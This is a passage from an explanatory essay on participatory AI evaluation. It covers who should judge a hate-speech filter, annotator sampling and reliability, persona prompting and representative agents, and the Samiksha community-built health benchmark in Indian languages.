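There is better evidence from counterspeech, a field close to the website's problem. Counterspeech means replying to hateful posts instead of deleting them, and researchers have been trying to automate it. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* and concluded that the involvement of affected people had declined. For several early datasets, staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that fight online hate wrote or corrected the replies. Nearly half of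 the resources in the review reused an existing dataset, and two-thirds of those used some version of CONAN, a collection that NGO workers had helped to create. In 26 cases, the studies' own authors or other academics annotated or evaluated the replies. The reviewers rated six studies as "consult", tentatively placed four more between "consult" and "include", and reported none in a higher mode.

When Dinkar and colleagues showed real hateful posts to five organisations that work against online gender-based violence, the staff asked when each post had been written, how widely it had spread and how many followers its author had. Some would answer a person with a large following sarcastically but try a kinder tone with someone who had few followers and might reconsider. One organisation suggested combining strategies in one reply to shut down the perpetrator, support the target and educate bystanders.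 Although reusing CONAN arguably keeps the NGO workers' knowledge in circulation, the datasets do not contain the details the staff asked for, and about 43 per cent of the resources did not even mention which group the hateful post had targeted.

The review did not test whether replies written in this way work better, but it shows that a few focus groups can find a gap shared by dozens of studies. Access is part of the problem. One study in the review used crowdworkers because, according to the paper, its team could not reach NGO staff directly.

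### Nine principles and three attempts to follow them

The four modes describe how much say people have, but a team also needs to know how to work with them. Caselli, Cibin and colleagues (2021), in *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing*, wrote nine principles for this. They had searched a large archive of papers on language technology for the word "community" and found that only nine of 100 papers engaged with a community of speakers. None of the nine directly involved that community in designing the technology. In plain terms, the principles are:

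1. Expect conflict as well as consensus, and expect researchers and participants to learn from each other.
2. Accept that design is disorderly and unfinished. People imagine using a tool before it exists and change it after they receive it.
3. Do not assume that the community is already there. It may form during the project.
4. Remember that language data come from people, and involve those people at each stage.
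5. Do not treat working with a community like scraping text from the web. Give something back, and explain what will happen to the data.
6. Keep designing after release, and build the tool so that the community can adapt it.
7. Use text as a means of meeting people's needs, not as an end in itself.
8. Assume neither that people are experts in technology nor that they know nothing about it, and accept it if they refuse to take part.
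9. Balance the community's goals against those of the researchers and the funders.

In an invented case, Mario is helping a village of about 600 people on the Black Sea run a radio station. The volunteers cannot fill the 24 hours a day their licence requires, so he suggests generating programmes with GPT-3. The model does not support the villagers' Ukrainian dialect, and it produces negative stereotypes about them. Mario neglected the fourth principle by not asking whose language the model was trained on.

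Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Design for Positive Impact*, assessed three of their own projects in Scotland against the principles and the four modes. In one, pairs of Scottish Gaelic speakers chatted about museum exhibits to produce data for a future chatbot. The researchers had largely set the task themselves and rated the project as a mixture of "consult" and "include". It did not follow the principles on conflict or on continuing to design, partly because it was an early pilot.

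Another project planned a careers chatbot for young people. Staff at the national careers service answered several rounds of anonymous questionnaires, designed to help them agree on what the chatbot should do. Only three of the 23 dropped out. The researchers rated the project as "own" for its goal and for what was open to discussion, but the owners were the careers staff, not the young people who would use the chatbot. A project can therefore score well on the scale while leaving out the people it is for, so it helps to check who the owners were when a report gives a rating of "own".

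In the third project, several NGOs helped to define categories of online gender-based violence, which the team would use to label data. This counted mostly as "collaborate". The work was slow. The NGOs were short of staff and had to postpone or cancel sessions, and after two years the team had no finished datasets or experiments.

Some of the principles were hard to follow because funders want detailed plans long before researchers have worked with a community. A team that takes the possibility of refusal seriously therefore has little to put in its application, and Wilson and colleagues note that planning no engagement is easier. They recommend using the principles and modes as flexible guides. All of them thought that participation had improved their work, but they were judging their own projects, the planned benefits had not yet reached the communities, and they describe their comparison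 with conventional methods as speculative.

### Participation-washing and co-optation

Better guidance will not help much if an organisation only wants to look participatory. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned of "participation-washing", or presenting a process as participatory when participants have no real influence over it. They pointed out that millions of people already take part in machine learning by labelling images or solving puzzles that keep bots off websites. Much of this work is unpaid and done without people's knowing consent. Even where cities require workshops before approving a building project, the experts who run them may not take residents' views into account.

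Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay people for such work. They also want consultations that suit their setting, and long partnerships where the aim is justice. They doubt that this fits a business that makes money by selling the same product in many places, because each new partnership takes time and money. If the website's supplier sold the filter abroad, the women who had helped set the threshold would not be the people affected by it. Sloane and colleagues conclude that genuinely just machine-learning products appear impossible under current commercial conditions. Their examples show how participation can go wrong, but they are not enough to establish that such products are impossible.

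Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add that others can exploit even a project that participants run themselves. Masakhane is an online community of more than 400 people who work on technology for African languages. Its members voted on meeting agendas, chose their own roles and produced translation benchmarks covering 39 African languages. Companies with more data and computing power could use the results to improve their own products without giving anything back. Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, kept the recordings from companies and insisted that any technology built with them should primarily benefit Māori people. Participants therefore don't fully control a project unless they also control what happens to its results, and a team should settle who will control the results before it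 collects any data.

Birhane and colleagues also describe limits to participation. A person can sit on a panel and never speak, and invitations tend not to reach people who have little time or cannot read well. Benefits such as confidence and shared knowledge come slowly and are hard to measure, so a cost-benefit analysis may miss them. A process run by a company also cannot replace democratic decisions. For example, a panel could reasonably advise on the website's own rules, but it should not decide which comments are illegal.

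### Is a little participation better than none?

One practitioner interviewed by Delgado and colleagues admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues, however, think that a little participation can be worse than none if it exploits people, strengthens those who already have power, or replaces something more meaningful.

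Whether two hours are worthwhile depends on their purpose. If the purpose is to gather information for the website, a short meeting may be enough to find a serious mistake, as it was in Denver. But the playground surveys show that people who do not know the alternatives can give answers that mislead planners.

If the website's operators are consulting people because they have a right to a say, a two-hour meeting about a removal notice gives them almost none. It could even leave them worse off if the operators later told critics that the groups under attack had approved the filter. The meeting also takes up their time. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the person surveying her earned $3 an hour "and my washing doesn't get done that day".

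The survey of 80 papers recorded how much say people had but not whether the systems served them better, so it cannot show whether having more say helps. Until there is evidence on this, a team with only two hours should use them for a decision that is still open and explain the alternatives before asking for opinions. It should pay the participants, tell them later what changed, and describe the meeting as a consultation.

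### Why general-purpose models make participation harder

The website would probably adapt a large language model that another company had built for many other uses, rather than train its filter from scratch. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that the people affected by such a model can shape it only so far. They call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it.

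Giving participants a say in general-purpose models is difficult for two reasons. First, a few well-funded organisations, mostly large technology companies, control the models and have little reason to share that control. Second, people know most about their own circumstances, while these models are meant to work everywhere. A teacher can judge the risks of using a particular tutoring program in her classroom, but it is much harder for her to say whether a general-purpose model should put being respectful above conveying clear intentions.

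Suresh and colleagues applied the four questions to what developers do now. People who compare pairs of responses to help train a model are in the "consult" mode on every question, because they can only rank what the developer shows them. Red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, falls between "consult" and "include". Public votes on a model's rules, which some AI companies have tried, come closer to "include" in their aims and choice of participants. But voters have no say over whether the company builds the model or what others use it for.

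They propose moving most participation away from the general-purpose model, which they call the foundation. Each field, such as health care or journalism, would have a "subfloor" above the foundation, with shared data, tests and rules. Non-profit organisations, unions or local governments would own it. The top layer, the "surface", would be a particular product in a particular place, and the people it affected could refuse it.

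One of their three hypothetical cases is a tool that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. At the subfloor, patient organisations would collect speech in their communities' dialects and accents, use it to adapt a shared speech-recognition model, and check the model for the risks that worried them most. A hospital could then discuss with its patients whether to use the tool without repeating all of that work. For hateful comments, the subfloor might be a group of anti-abuse organisations that kept a common set of categories and tests, while each website settled its threshold with its own readers.

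This seems a sensible division of labour, because it asks people about things they know and lets many products use the answers. Those products would still depend on the company that made the foundation, and an adapted model inherits the foundation's faults. Suresh and colleagues hope that organisations acting together could put pressure on the company, for example by licensing journalists' work through a union. They acknowledge that a large subfloor could also concentrate power, that it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that the work could fall on people who are already overworked.

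### Recording and enforcing what participants are promised

Whatever mode a project chooses, participants need a way to check whether their contribution made a difference, including after the next software update. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) looked at the public documents of four participatory AI projects in city planning. Three projects clearly described how they recruited people, but only one gave its terms of payment. None fully documented which contributions led to which changes, though they may have kept better records privately.

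Mushkani proposes a "Participation Ledger", a record that a computer can check. Each entry would record what someone contributed, their role, the uses they agreed to and how they were paid. It would also link the contribution to any change the developers made in response, and link that change to a test they could rerun on later versions.

Suppose women tell the website that its filter keeps deleting posts in which they quote abuse they have received. The developers would record the complaint, fix the fault and save a set of such posts as a test. If the filter failed that test after the model's supplier released a new version, an authorised representative could issue a "capability voucher" asking the website to pause the filter. The women could also earn credits each time their test caught a fault, and the website might turn those credits into payment.

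Mushkani checked that the necessary information fits into a standard format but has not yet reported using the ledger in a working public service. A voucher would bind only an organisation that had agreed to honour it, in its own policies or in a contract with a supplier. Mushkani also warns that organisations might fill in the forms without giving up any power, and that the records could expose people to surveillance. This would be especially dangerous for people reporting abuse. The design therefore allows pseudonyms and credits for whole groups, but someone would still have to decide who could see the records and how to remove a person who wanted to withdraw.

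## Choosing who judges, and whether a model can stand in for them

Once the news website has decided which questions about its filter are open, it must find people to answer them. It could ask its readers, pay crowd workers, commission a poll, approach the groups under attack or the organisations that represent them, or put a "report a mistake" button on every removal notice. Dai (2026) argues in *Who is the public?* that this choice also affects which concerns come up. A survey of current readers, for example, misses anyone who left because of the abuse.

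| Group | What they can tell the website | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Current readers | How the filter behaves in ordinary use | People who left, and people who never came |
| Paid crowd workers | Answers to detailed questions, quickly | People who are rarely online or will not work for the pay |
| A representative sample | How common a view is | Enough members of any small group |
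| Members of a group under attack | What a comment means to its targets | Members with no link to whoever is recruiting |
| Civil-society organisations | Patterns across many cases | People whom no organisation represents |
| Anyone who files a report | Problems nobody thought to ask about | People who do not notice the problem or expect no reply |

### Users, crowd workers and people who use neither

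Chat logs from ordinary use show what people do when no researcher has set them a task, but not why they asked a question or what they did with the answer. Researchers can find that out by recruiting people for a study, but this makes the setting less natural. At a workshop that Dai ran in Berkeley in August 2026, Serina Chang, who led the ChatBench study, described this as a direct trade-off between naturalism and control.

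The workshop also discussed who signs up for such studies. A typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Nobody at the workshop was sure how such low pay affects participants' answers.

Logs leave out people who do not use the technology, and crowd workers are a poor substitute for them. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, cite a Pew survey from June 2025 in which 66 per cent of Americans had never used ChatGPT. When they asked a similar question of 500 American workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, fewer than 5 per cent had never used a chat model. The questions differed slightly, since Pew's was about only one product, and the national figure is now well over a year old, but the gap was far too large for the wording to explain.

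The people missing from model evaluations want different things from a model than regular users do. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 94 regular users of chat models and 136 people who used them rarely or never. The second group was over four times as likely to put physical tasks among their three most important, and 60 per cent more likely to choose caring for others. Regular users gave more weight to writing and creative work, which researchers already test heavily.

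In 23 interviews, people who rarely or never used chat models described problems such as coordinating a family's schedules or finding a dentist when every practice wanted them to book online. Many were willing to learn, including one who had been waiting for her younger sister to show her how ChatGPT worked.

A team can correct for some of this by screening out regular users until it has enough other people, as Zhou and colleagues did for their survey, or by giving those people's answers more weight. But Zhou and colleagues also recruited online, so all their participants could use a computer or phone. A team that wants to hear from people who struggle with both will have to recruit offline.

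### Representative samples and small groups

Polls can correct a company's impression of what the public thinks. At the Berkeley workshop, Emma Pierson presented results showing that AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Dai would trust polls for coarse judgements like this one, but not for exact percentages.

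A representative sample can still contain almost none of the people a filter is meant to protect. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of the population and a website picks ten people at random to judge a comment. Each person has a 95 per cent chance of being from outside the group, so the chance that all ten are is 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60 per cent. With three to five annotators, which is more usual, the chance that the group is absent is between 77 and 86 per cent. The website would need 45 people to have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one member.

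One member's view cannot represent the whole group's. The website would need to ask about 96 members to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of the group finds a comment hateful, and a random poll would have to reach about 1,900 people to find that many. International surveys have the same problem. In August 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) published a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries on AI and democracy. An average of 16 people per country may be enough for a broad picture of the world, but it is too few to learn much about any one country.

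It also matters whether the same people judge every comment. If the website draws a new panel of ten for each comment, about 40 per cent of panels will include someone from the group, usually one person whom the other nine can outvote. If it keeps the same ten, there is a 60 per cent chance that the group has no say on any comment.

The obvious remedy is to reserve seats for the group. Two seats out of ten would give it four times its share of the population, and the website's operators would have to decide whether to weight those votes back down. They should if they want to know what the public as a whole thinks. But if they want to know what counts as abuse of that group, there is a good argument for keeping the extra weight, as Gordon and colleagues proposed for harassment.

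### Recruiting affected people

*RelAItionship Building* covers 37 projects. They most often recruited participants through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, which 22 projects used, while ten used personal networks. Researchers usually started the recruitment, and participants did so in only five projects. Twenty projects did not explain how they had recruited at least one of the groups involved, which makes it hard for others to learn from them or to judge who was left out.

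The five researchers interviewed for that study all relied on people they already knew. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without finding a partner. Another still wrote to strangers, because relying on existing contacts would mean hearing about the same interests every time. A third left out one group because including it could have added years to the project, mostly for legal and ethical approvals, and regretted doing so.

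Organisations solve part of this problem because communities already know them. Their staff have also seen many cases, which is why the groups that Dinkar and colleagues consulted could say how a reply to a hateful post should depend on who wrote it. But organisations have limited time and their own priorities. An organisation may also disagree with many of the people it represents, so a website that consults only the organisation's director should not report the result as the community's view.

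Some people have a stake in a system without using it or being its target. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers who influenced AI systems without a direct contract with them. For the website, this group would include everyone whose old comments became training data. There are too many of them to invite to a meeting. Ajmani and colleagues also doubt that accepting broad terms of service online counts as consent.

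The website could instead let people volunteer reports of problems. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose evaluating systems after release by collecting and combining reports from the public. This can reveal a fault that no test designer imagined, but it is much worse at showing how common the fault is. Two hundred complaints about deleted posts might mean that the filter fails often, or that one campaign asked its supporters to complain. To find out which, the website would need to compare the reports with a random sample of deleted posts.

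Letting everyone take part in an evaluation also gives them little say if they can answer only one question. In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao (2024) criticised volunteer projects that described themselves as democratic but mostly asked people to rate or rank responses by quality. A reporting form with a free-text box gives people more say over what the evaluation covers.

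### More items or more annotators per item

A website with money for 1,000 ratings could buy one rating for each of 1,000 comments, or twenty for each of 50. Rating more comments covers more kinds of abuse, while using more annotators per comment gives a better picture of how people see each one. Projects commonly use three to five annotators per item.

Ratings from too few people can be unreliable, as an example from outside language technology shows. For *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how safe a street looked in a photograph. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. Only a small share of the variation in single ratings (r = 0.138) reflected real differences between photographs.

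Averaging k ratings raises that share to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The square root of the result is the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with the average rating, even if it predicts the population's view perfectly. Here the limit was about 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. A developer who tested a perfect model against single ratings would see a correlation of about 0.37 and probably conclude that the model was bad.

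In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used five datasets in which annotators sorted items into categories to study how to divide a fixed budget between items and annotators. About 1,000 ratings were enough to compare two models reliably, provided that each item had more than ten annotators. But the best split depends on the measure. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, a test scored against the majority vote needs many items with few annotators each, while a test of how well a model reproduces the spread of opinion needs more annotators per item.

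That work assumed that different people annotated each item. In practice, one person usually rates many items, so a single harsh annotator can affect a large part of the results. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated one model that answered just as human annotators had, and another with 30 per cent of its answers randomly altered. Then they counted how many ratings a statistical test needed to tell the two apart.

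In one of their datasets, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Comparing the models on the share of people choosing each answer took 1,000 ratings, and worked best with 100 people rating each of ten conversations. Comparing them on the majority answer took 5,000 ratings, with 40 people rating each of 125 conversations.

In a second dataset, of social media comments, the same people rated all twenty comments in a batch. Majority-vote accuracy worked best there with one annotator per comment and needed 2,500 ratings. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed to be enough, so a team that did the same would have collected too few.

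These figures are a guide to statistical reliability only. Ten conversations may be enough to detect that one simulated model is worse, but they cannot cover the many ways a chatbot might be unsafe. Most comments in the second dataset also have only about five ratings, so the simulation had to reuse ratings to imitate larger panels. I would take ten annotators per item as a starting point for contested material and then run a pilot, keeping a code for each annotator so the team can see who rated what.

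Evaluations by experts still need several judges. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's responses on mental health. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected differences between the responses. Averaging all three experts' ratings raised the reliability to at most 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes because they followed different clinical approaches. More experts would make the average steadier, but it would still combine approaches that give different advice.

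### Whether demographic traits predict judgements

Teams often recruit by age, gender and race in the hope of capturing a range of views, and there is evidence that groups do judge differently. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews this research, including a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues which found that annotators' political and racial attitudes were related to their toxicity judgments, including those of African American English. Other researchers found that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic posts as more toxic than other annotators do. But a study of four less charged tasks found no significant differences between men and women.

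Knowing that groups differ is not enough to predict what a particular member will say. Inferring an individual's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that white annotators are on average more likely to label African American English as toxic, which does not mean that every white annotator is.

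Even a large difference between groups may not help predict individual judgements. Suppose that 80 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men find a comment toxic, and that a panel has equal numbers of each. Someone who guesses "toxic" for every panellist will be right 70 per cent of the time. Knowing each panellist's gender would not improve that accuracy, because most men also find the comment toxic, so the best guess for everyone is still "toxic".

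Orlikowski and colleagues tested this on toxicity ratings from 5,002 American annotators. They started with a model that learned each annotator's habits separately, then added a component shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also assigned people to random groups. The real groups did not significantly improve the model. For men, it scored 67.7 out of 100 with the real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones.

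Demographic traits may have added little because the model already had each person's earlier ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore also looked at annotators the model had never seen. They used nearly 150,000 ratings by 2,614 people on five subjects, including politeness and offensiveness. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, with and without each annotator's age, gender, race and education.

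These traits helped somewhat for annotators in the training data, though much less than a plain identification number did, and added almost nothing for new annotators. They had mainly helped with people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, which let the model identify the individual. The model had learned very little about how groups such as older women rate offensive comments.

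This is strong evidence against using four broad traits to guess what a stranger thinks of an ordinary text. It is weaker for texts about a particular group, because groups seem to differ more over these texts and neither study focused on them. Other characteristics may be more useful. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does.

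The website should still reserve seats for the groups under attack, because they are entitled to a say and know things about the abuse that others do not. But the members of a panel balanced by age, gender and race could all think alike. Asking applicants whether they have been harassed online and what they think a website should tolerate would probably widen the range of views more than balancing demographics.

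### Models that answer in place of people

Recruiting people is slow, so many teams would like an LLM judge to do some of the rating. Others use persona prompting, in which they describe someone, such as a 60-year-old woman with a college degree, and ask the model to answer as she would.

Persona prompting depends on the link between traits and judgements, which proved weak above. When Orlikowski and colleagues gave such descriptions to a Llama 3 model not trained on the annotators' ratings, it predicted individual answers poorly, and adding the traits did not consistently help. Larger and newer models may do better, but their predictions would still be based on only four facts about each person.

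The models' guesses might also be harmful. Earlier studies cited by Orlikowski and colleagues found that models caricature or misrepresent social groups when playing their members. A website that ran the same persona a thousand times would get a thousand responses based on one model's idea of that group, which could easily be mistaken for a large sample of people.

Models also tend to make people seem more alike than they are. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that leading models reflect a fairly narrow set of human values. In one 2024 experiment, agents assigned opposing political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated.

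Anthis and colleagues found something similar when they had agents representing invented people discuss rules for groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 debates, the agents agreed so readily that the discussion ended at the earliest possible point. Real people might also have accepted a vaguely worded policy, so this does not prove that the models were suppressing disagreement. But the researchers saw little conflict until they switched to a task in which agents divided a fixed budget, where more money for one priority meant less for another.

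A related weakness of LLM judges is that they are least dependable when the decision is close. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared people's and models' assessments of systems that write long research answers. People and models agreed more often when the systems differed clearly, but among only the best systems, models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Developers usually need help with close comparisons, since they rarely have to choose between a good system and an obviously bad one. A team can check how far to trust its judge by having people rate some of the same responses, as Samiksha's builders did.

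### Agents that deliberate for a person

A persona is a guess about somebody the team has never met, whereas an agent can interview a real person and then argue for that person's views. Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago call these "pluralistic agents" and tested them with 746 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each participant took part, in random order, in three processes for dividing a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety.

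In the direct process, the participant joined a written discussion with four AI agents playing invented people. In the agent process, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the baseline, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy from that interview and four mock ones. Participants rated their satisfaction during and after each process and answered questions about fairness, such as whether the process had upheld ethical standards. At the end, they compared all three on a scale from 1 to 10.

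They gave the direct process 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. On fairness, the direct process and the agents did not differ significantly. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and the direct process, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness.

The main figure of 68 per cent is based on the questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The same calculation gives 58 per cent for the final comparison and 40 per cent for the ratings people gave while a process was under way. Agents did better than the single model on every measure, but how close they came to direct participation is less certain because it depends on which measure of satisfaction is used.

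The direct process was also an odd standard for comparison, because nobody in it talked to another person. One participant found it hard to keep up with "the AI bots". When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans instead, half preferred that and half preferred an agent. The people who were happiest with all three processes tended to have used AI before and to like it. Since almost everyone on Prolific had used a chat model by 2025, the study probably included few of the people most reluctant to let an agent speak for them.

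Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately. Some still felt shut out, and one wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Another said the agent had been "steamrolled". People who happened to get a less cooperative agent liked the agent process more, compared with speaking for themselves.

That preference could cause trouble if everyone acted on it. In almost 6,000 further discussions between agents representing invented people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if they had told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Speaking later in the discussion also helped. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. In a public consultation, someone who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it might get more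 say than a neighbour with equally strong views. Four in five participants in the main study were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. The organiser could reduce the problem by giving everyone the same model and a fixed number of words, though nobody has tested how well such limits work.

### When a stand-in is acceptable

The strongest reason to use agents is scale. Nobody can attend every consultation that affects them, and most people will never have time to learn the technical background to decisions such as whether a model should have access to biological data. An agent could take part in hundreds of discussions after one interview. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss material that a company could not show to the public, such as its security weaknesses.

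Their experiment did not test either benefit, since its topics were not confidential and each participant handled only three. If an agent in a confidential discussion changes its position because of a document that the person is not allowed to read, that person cannot tell whether the document would have persuaded them. Someone independent, with permission to see the document, would have to check on their behalf.

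An agent also works from what a person thought before the discussion began. In the 2026 study, participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and 13.9 after an agent had represented them. This small difference suggests that people rethink more when they argue for themselves. The difference might be larger in a longer meeting with other people, and the agent would then be arguing for a view that the person would have given up had they attended.

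If the website only needs information, a model is an acceptable stand-in wherever its answers roughly match people's, which the website can check on a sample. It should check each targeted group separately, because a model that agrees with readers in general could be wrong about nearly every comment aimed at 5 per cent of them. Personas are also useful for trying out a questionnaire, where a wrong answer does no harm.

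If the website's operators are asking people because they have a right to be heard, a persona gives nobody a say, however accurate its predictions, because no actual person has taken part. An agent might give someone a say if that person chose to use it, could read its answers, and could correct them or take over before the decision was final.

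## Building a test with a community

The health service could test its symptom chatbot on an existing set of medical questions, but many of these sets come from examinations for doctors, and patients ask different things. A woman in India might want to know how to get more iron without eating meat, or how to change gynaecologists without awkwardness when hers tells her mother everything. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) wrote both examples after interviewing Indian health organisations to prepare Samiksha, a health benchmark in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Their paper, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describes the steps that failed as well as those that worked.

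### Samiksha: interviews and questions

Microsoft Research India, CIP and Karya built Samiksha between June and August 2025. Karya offers paid data work to people with few other opportunities. In the first phase, researchers interviewed a representative from each of five civil-society organisations that work on health with local communities. Four of the organisations had already run a chatbot. The researchers had hoped to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but the organisations had only a few hours to spare, so they held looser conversations instead. The researchers did not pay the organisations.

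The interviews produced eight themes, including maternal health, chronic conditions and caring for older relatives. Interviewees also raised a point that outsiders might have missed, that some women find it easier to ask a chatbot about sex or contraception than to ask their families. The researchers therefore kept reproductive health in the test and let question writers skip any topic they disliked.

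In the second phase, Karya recruited 15 native speakers, five for each language, to write questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Together they wrote 810 questions. One person had dengue and had heard that papaya leaves would help. Another had diabetes and did not feel like taking tablets. A third asked how to complain about a local health centre that demanded money for everything. In one household, the older women said that a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevented it.

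Doctors would probably have thought of dengue and diabetes, but perhaps not of the health centre or the argument at home. Nobody asked doctors to write a set for comparison, so the study cannot show how much they would have missed.

Karya paid 10 rupees (about 11 US cents) per question, or roughly $91 for the whole set. That excludes the cost of the coordinators, who trained the writers and sent back questions that were too generic or sounded like a textbook. Their guidance also influenced what the writers asked. After seeing an example about snakebite, several asked about rat bites. The questions tended to be less urgent than the ones people ask in practice.

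Real questions could have corrected this. Data workers translated and adapted 260 questions from a working chatbot's logs into each language. But many, such as "Tell me about implants", came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone, so the researchers left them out of the evaluation.

### Samiksha: rating the answers

In the third phase, 23 data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated answers from three models: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model. They received 20 rupees per rating task. For each answer, they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four points and recorded a voice note explaining each choice:

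- Is the language clear, correct and easy to understand?
- Does the answer address the question and give useful information?
- Does the information seem trustworthy and correct, judging by general knowledge?
- Is there enough detail without too much length or repetition?

They also compared answers in pairs and picked the one they personally preferred.

Participation changed the questions in Samiksha much more than the scoring, and this rubric could have been written without interviewing five organisations. The organisations wanted a chatbot to begin by finding out what the user had left out, which was also a main difficulty in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots. They also wanted answers that took account of the user's family and did not rush to a diagnosis. But Samiksha gives the model one question and scores one answer, so a chatbot that sensibly asked for more information could lose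 marks for being incomplete.

Samiksha has no reference answers. Hamna and colleagues explain that doctors' time is expensive and that open questions about people's lives have no single correct answer. The second reason is convincing for a question about feeding a household of several generations. It is less convincing for questions about whether papaya leaves treat dengue or whether wearing jeans at night makes women infertile. A doctor could list the facts and warnings that any safe answer needs without prescribing its wording or tone.

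This gap matters because the raters were poorly equipped to fill it. The 15 question writers were between 19 and 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They can say whether an answer is clear, but they might still trust a fluent answer that contains a dangerous mistake. In feedback surveys, participants said accuracy was hard to rate, and Hamna and colleagues now recommend a separate rubric for experts. Until someone applies one, Samiksha's results can show which answers young, educated chatbot users prefer, but not which model gives safer medical advice.

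### Why people and LLM judges disagreed

The researchers also had GPT-4o and Sarvam-M score the answers. Both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people gave lower and more varied scores. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's. For helpfulness, Sarvam-M's scores correlated with people's at 0.02, which is not significantly different from zero.

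Hamna and colleagues take the wider spread of human scores as a sign that people noticed faults the models missed. They may be right, but inconsistent rating would also widen the spread and limit the correlation that even a perfect judge could reach. Readers cannot calculate that limit for Samiksha because the paper does not report how many people rated each answer or how well they agreed.

The limits for single ratings were about 0.52 in the study of mental-health replies and about 0.37 in the study of street photographs, so noise could explain a good part of Samiksha's low figure. Noise could explain all of it only if less than 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences between answers, which would make the human ratings almost worthless. The judges' near-ceiling scores must also have lowered the correlation, because a judge that gives almost every answer full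 marks hardly separates good answers from bad ones.

The paired comparisons are better evidence of a real difference between the human raters and GPT-4o. People preferred Qwen3 in all three languages, strongly in Hindi and Kannada, while GPT-4o chose Sarvam-M in all three. Random mistakes by the raters would have pulled the results towards a tie, not reversed the order. The researchers had included Sarvam-M as a judge partly to see whether it would favour its own answers, but it chose Qwen3.

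However, each language had only seven or eight raters on average, so the preferences of a few people could account for much of the result. Both judges are also old models now. The simplest way to settle the question would be to have several people rate the same 200 answers. If they agreed with one another much more than with a current LLM judge, the problem would lie with the judge.

Hamna and colleagues suggest having LLM judges sort the answers and send the most important or risky ones to people. But a judge that cannot identify the answers people would mark down cannot choose which ones people need to see. Human rating may also be more affordable than it sounds. At 20 rupees per rating, rating all 810 answers from a new model once would cost about $180, plus the coordinators' time, and rating each answer ten times would cost about $1,800. Automation becomes necessary mainly when a team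 wants to test dozens of models in many languages.

### Thick evaluations

Samiksha's researchers chose the four points on which people rated answers. A community might choose quite different ones, as Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) found in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, when they studied AI-generated images. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished a thin description of a wink, that someone closed one eye, from a thick description, which includes what the wink meant to the people involved.

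They worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who wrote prompts about their own cultures, assessed the resulting images alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately did not define a good representation. Participants raised five kinds of problem:

- **Incorrectness:** a picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower had the wrong shape.
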